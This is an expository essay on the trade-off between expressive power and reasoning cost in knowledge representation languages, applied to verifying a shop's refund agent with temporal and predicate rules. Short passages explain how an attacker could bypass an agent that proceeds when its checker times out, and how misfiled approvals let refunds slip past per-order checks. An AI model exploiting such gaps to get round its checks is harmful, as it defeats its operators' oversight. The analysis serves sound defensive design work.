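Levesque and Brachman also compare two tiny languages for describing classes of objects. FL⁻ has three constructs: "and", "has at least one R", and "all its Rs are Cs". FL adds a way to narrow a relation, for example from "child" to "female child". The task is to determine whether the definitions of two classes imply that one contains the other. For FL⁻, this takes time proportional to the square of the length of the definitions. For FL, it is at least as hard as testing whether a propositional formula is valid.

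Neither language has "or" or "not", but narrowing a relation brings back reasoning by cases. Take the class of shops in which

- a manager reviews every order that has a complaint, and
- a manager reviews every order whose complaints all have answers.

Suppose a shop has two rules. A manager must review every order that has a complaint, and a manager must review every order whose complaints all have answers. Together these rules cover every order, because "all its complaints have answers" is trivially true of an order with no complaints. A program that compares definitions part by part would miss this, since neither rule is enough alone. FL⁻ can't express either rule, because it can't narrow the relation "order" to certain orders.

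### Equal expressiveness, unequal difficulty

The comparison of FL⁻ and FL suggests that more expressive languages are harder to reason with. *A Formal Definition for the Expressive Power of Knowledge Representation Languages* (Baader, 1990) made it possible to test this by defining when one language can express another. Under this definition, one set of formulas expresses another if their models match on all the predicates of the original set, apart from renaming. The new set may also use auxiliary predicates. Two languages have the same expressive power if each can express every set of formulas in the other.

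The language FL₀ has only "and" and "all its Rs are Cs", and every definition must be written out in full. TL is the same except that a definition may use names defined elsewhere. They have the same expressive power, because anyone can replace a name with its definition. But comparing classes takes quadratic time in FL₀ and is co-NP-complete in TL, so there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for comparing classes in TL.

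The difference comes from length. Suppose each of twenty definitions uses the previous name twice. Written out in full, the last one contains the original name 2²⁰ times, or 1,048,576. The FL₀ algorithm is fast only relative to the length of this expanded text, whereas the TL version has twenty lines. Baader prefers the compact language in such cases, even though its complexity looks worse.

Extra expressiveness can also leave the complexity of reasoning unchanged. Adding "has at least one R" to FL₀ gives FL⁻, which Baader proves is more expressive, but comparing classes in FL⁻ still takes quadratic time.

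Propositional logic shows the same effect. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares many restricted forms of propositional formula, each able to express everything that propositional logic can. If a formula is a series of "and" groups joined by "or", a program can test its consistency by looking for one group without a contradiction. But converting thirty statements of the form "p or q", all with different propositions, into this form produces 2³⁰ groups. Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to list the questions they need answered, then choose the most succinct form that lets a program answer them quickly.

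They also point out that a designer can write rules in an expressive language and have a program translate them beforehand into the restricted language the machine uses. Planners do this when they ground a first-order description.

So the trade-off isn't a strict law, though it does hold when one language contains another, because an algorithm for the larger language also works for the smaller. Predicate logic contains propositional logic, and no change of notation will make full predicate logic decidable. But a designer can't assume that a weak language is easy to work with. Robie (2006) objects that the benefits credited to the rule of least power belong to certain languages that happen to be weak. Other weak languages are complex, hard to read and unpredictable.

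### Doyle and Patil's reply

Doyle and Patil drew on experience with NIKL, one of the restricted languages of the 1980s. They list many ordinary concepts that such languages can't define. Defining "legally employable" requires "or", because the person must be old enough and either a citizen or a legal immigrant. Defining "unemployed" requires "not". Defining "at risk of infection" requires a definition that refers to itself, because it covers anyone in contact with a person who is infected or at risk.

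When a restricted language can't define a concept, users have to enter it as an undefined label, and the system can't work out how it relates to other concepts. When researchers rewrote ABEL, a medical diagnosis program, in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of the program's concepts. Some of the others, such as natural kinds, had no exact definition in any language. ABEL is only one program, and Patil had written the original, but another team reported a similar experience. If these cases are typical, the designers gave up expressiveness to speed up classification, even though most concepts couldn't be classified.

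Users also work around the language. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained drug treatments, had used the same notion of cause and could share software. The people who rewrote the two programs in NIKL couldn't express everything they needed, so they invented different ways of storing the rest outside the language, and the programs were no longer compatible.

The same could happen with agent policies. Suppose two shops have the same Cedar policy, but only one shop's software removes the attribute "approved" after each refund. An analysis of the policy will give the same result for both, although only one shop requires a new approval for each refund. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn themselves warn that clumsy workarounds for a language that is too limited can make a system complex and unclear.

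Doyle and Patil's most general objection is to judging a system by its worst case. However fast a system is, some task will need a faster answer. Most uses aren't matters of life and death, and a user can interrupt a query that takes too long. NIKL's classifier needed exponential time in the worst case but was quick in practice, though partly because so few concepts had definitions to compare. Doyle and Patil would judge a system by its expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. This measure would also count the effort of people who have to fit their knowledge into a narrow language. A designer might allow a few uses of "or" instead of banning it, much as people understand clauses inside clauses if they go only three or four deep.

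This is a better standard than the worst case, but it is hard to apply. Doyle and Patil offer no method for calculating the most useful response. Average performance is also a poor guide when someone is attacking the agent. If the agent goes ahead whenever its checker times out, an attacker can bypass the check by finding an input that makes the checker slow. An agent that stops instead is safer, though the attacker can still delay it.

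### Description logics since 1991

The later history of description logics partly supports both sides. In the 1990s researchers developed algorithms for much more expressive description logics, and reasoners such as FaCT worked well on many practical problems despite slow worst cases. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted OWL, a family of languages based largely on such logics. Doyle and Patil were right that a language can be useful without a fast worst case. But designers kept most of these logics decidable, so that a reasoner is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, even if it takes a long time.

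Restricted languages have also done well in practice. OWL 2, released in 2009, includes a restricted language called OWL 2 EL, in which reasoning takes polynomial time. It suits SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary of about 300,000 concepts, which the reasoner ELK could classify in about five seconds in 2011. Doyle and Patil thought restricted languages would serve large practical applications like this one badly.

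OWL 2 EL keeps "has an R that is a C" and drops "all its Rs are Cs", which FL₀ had kept. Once a designer can add any statement of the form "every C is a D", reasoning with "and" and "all" takes exponential time in the worst case, while reasoning with "and" and "has an R that is a C" takes polynomial time. The early designers were right that restricting the language could help, but they had kept the construct that makes reasoning harder.

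### A verified wrong rule or a partly verified right one

Suppose a model checker has fully verified that the refund agent obeys

always (refund → once approved)

This formula permits every refund after the first approval of any order. The proof therefore rules out unapproved refunds only until that first approval, which could come five minutes after the shop opens.

A propositional rule can also be wrong by being too strict. Under "always ¬refund", the agent may prepare refunds but a person has to pay them, which takes staff time. This formula entails the predicate rule, so verifying it is enough to prove that the agent never refunds an order without approval.

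The third option is to prove the predicate rule for part of the system. Say the shop gets 1,000 refund requests in a month, each for $80, and 50 of them are for orders that no manager has approved. The prover succeeds for the part of the software that handles requests from the website, but runs out of time on the part that handles email. Five of the 50 unapproved requests come by email. If a person spends $3 worth of time on each refund that the agent may not pay, the options compare as follows:

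| What the shop has verified | Most it can lose on unapproved requests | Staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional refund rule, whole system | $4,000 | $0 |
| Ban on refunds by the agent, whole system | $0 | $3,000 |
| Predicate refund rule, website only | $400 | $0 |

With these invented figures, the partly verified right rule is the best choice. If each order cost $8,000, that rule would leave $40,000 at risk, and the ban would be better. So Levesque and Brachman's caution makes sense when mistakes are very expensive, provided the simpler rule is too strict rather than too weak. The comparison also illustrates Doyle and Patil's point, since the choice depends on the cost of each outcome as well as on how much of the system the designer has verified.

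The $400 limit assumes that the two parts of the software are separate. If the part that handles email can add false entries to the table of approvals, the website may pay those refunds too, and the proof for the website no longer protects the shop. Completing 90% of a proof may therefore reduce the risk by less than 90%.

If its record of approvals is reliable, the shop can also use a monitor to enforce the predicate rule on the part without a proof. It won't know in advance how often the monitor will have to intervene.

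If software splits the log into a separate trace for each order, *refund* and *approved* can only refer to that trace's order. The propositional rule is then true of every trace exactly when the predicate rule is true of the whole log, so propositional logic is the weakest logic that will do. But the splitting software has replaced the quantifier, and the propositional check doesn't cover that software. If the software files an approval of order A under order B, the agent can refund B without approval and every trace will still pass.
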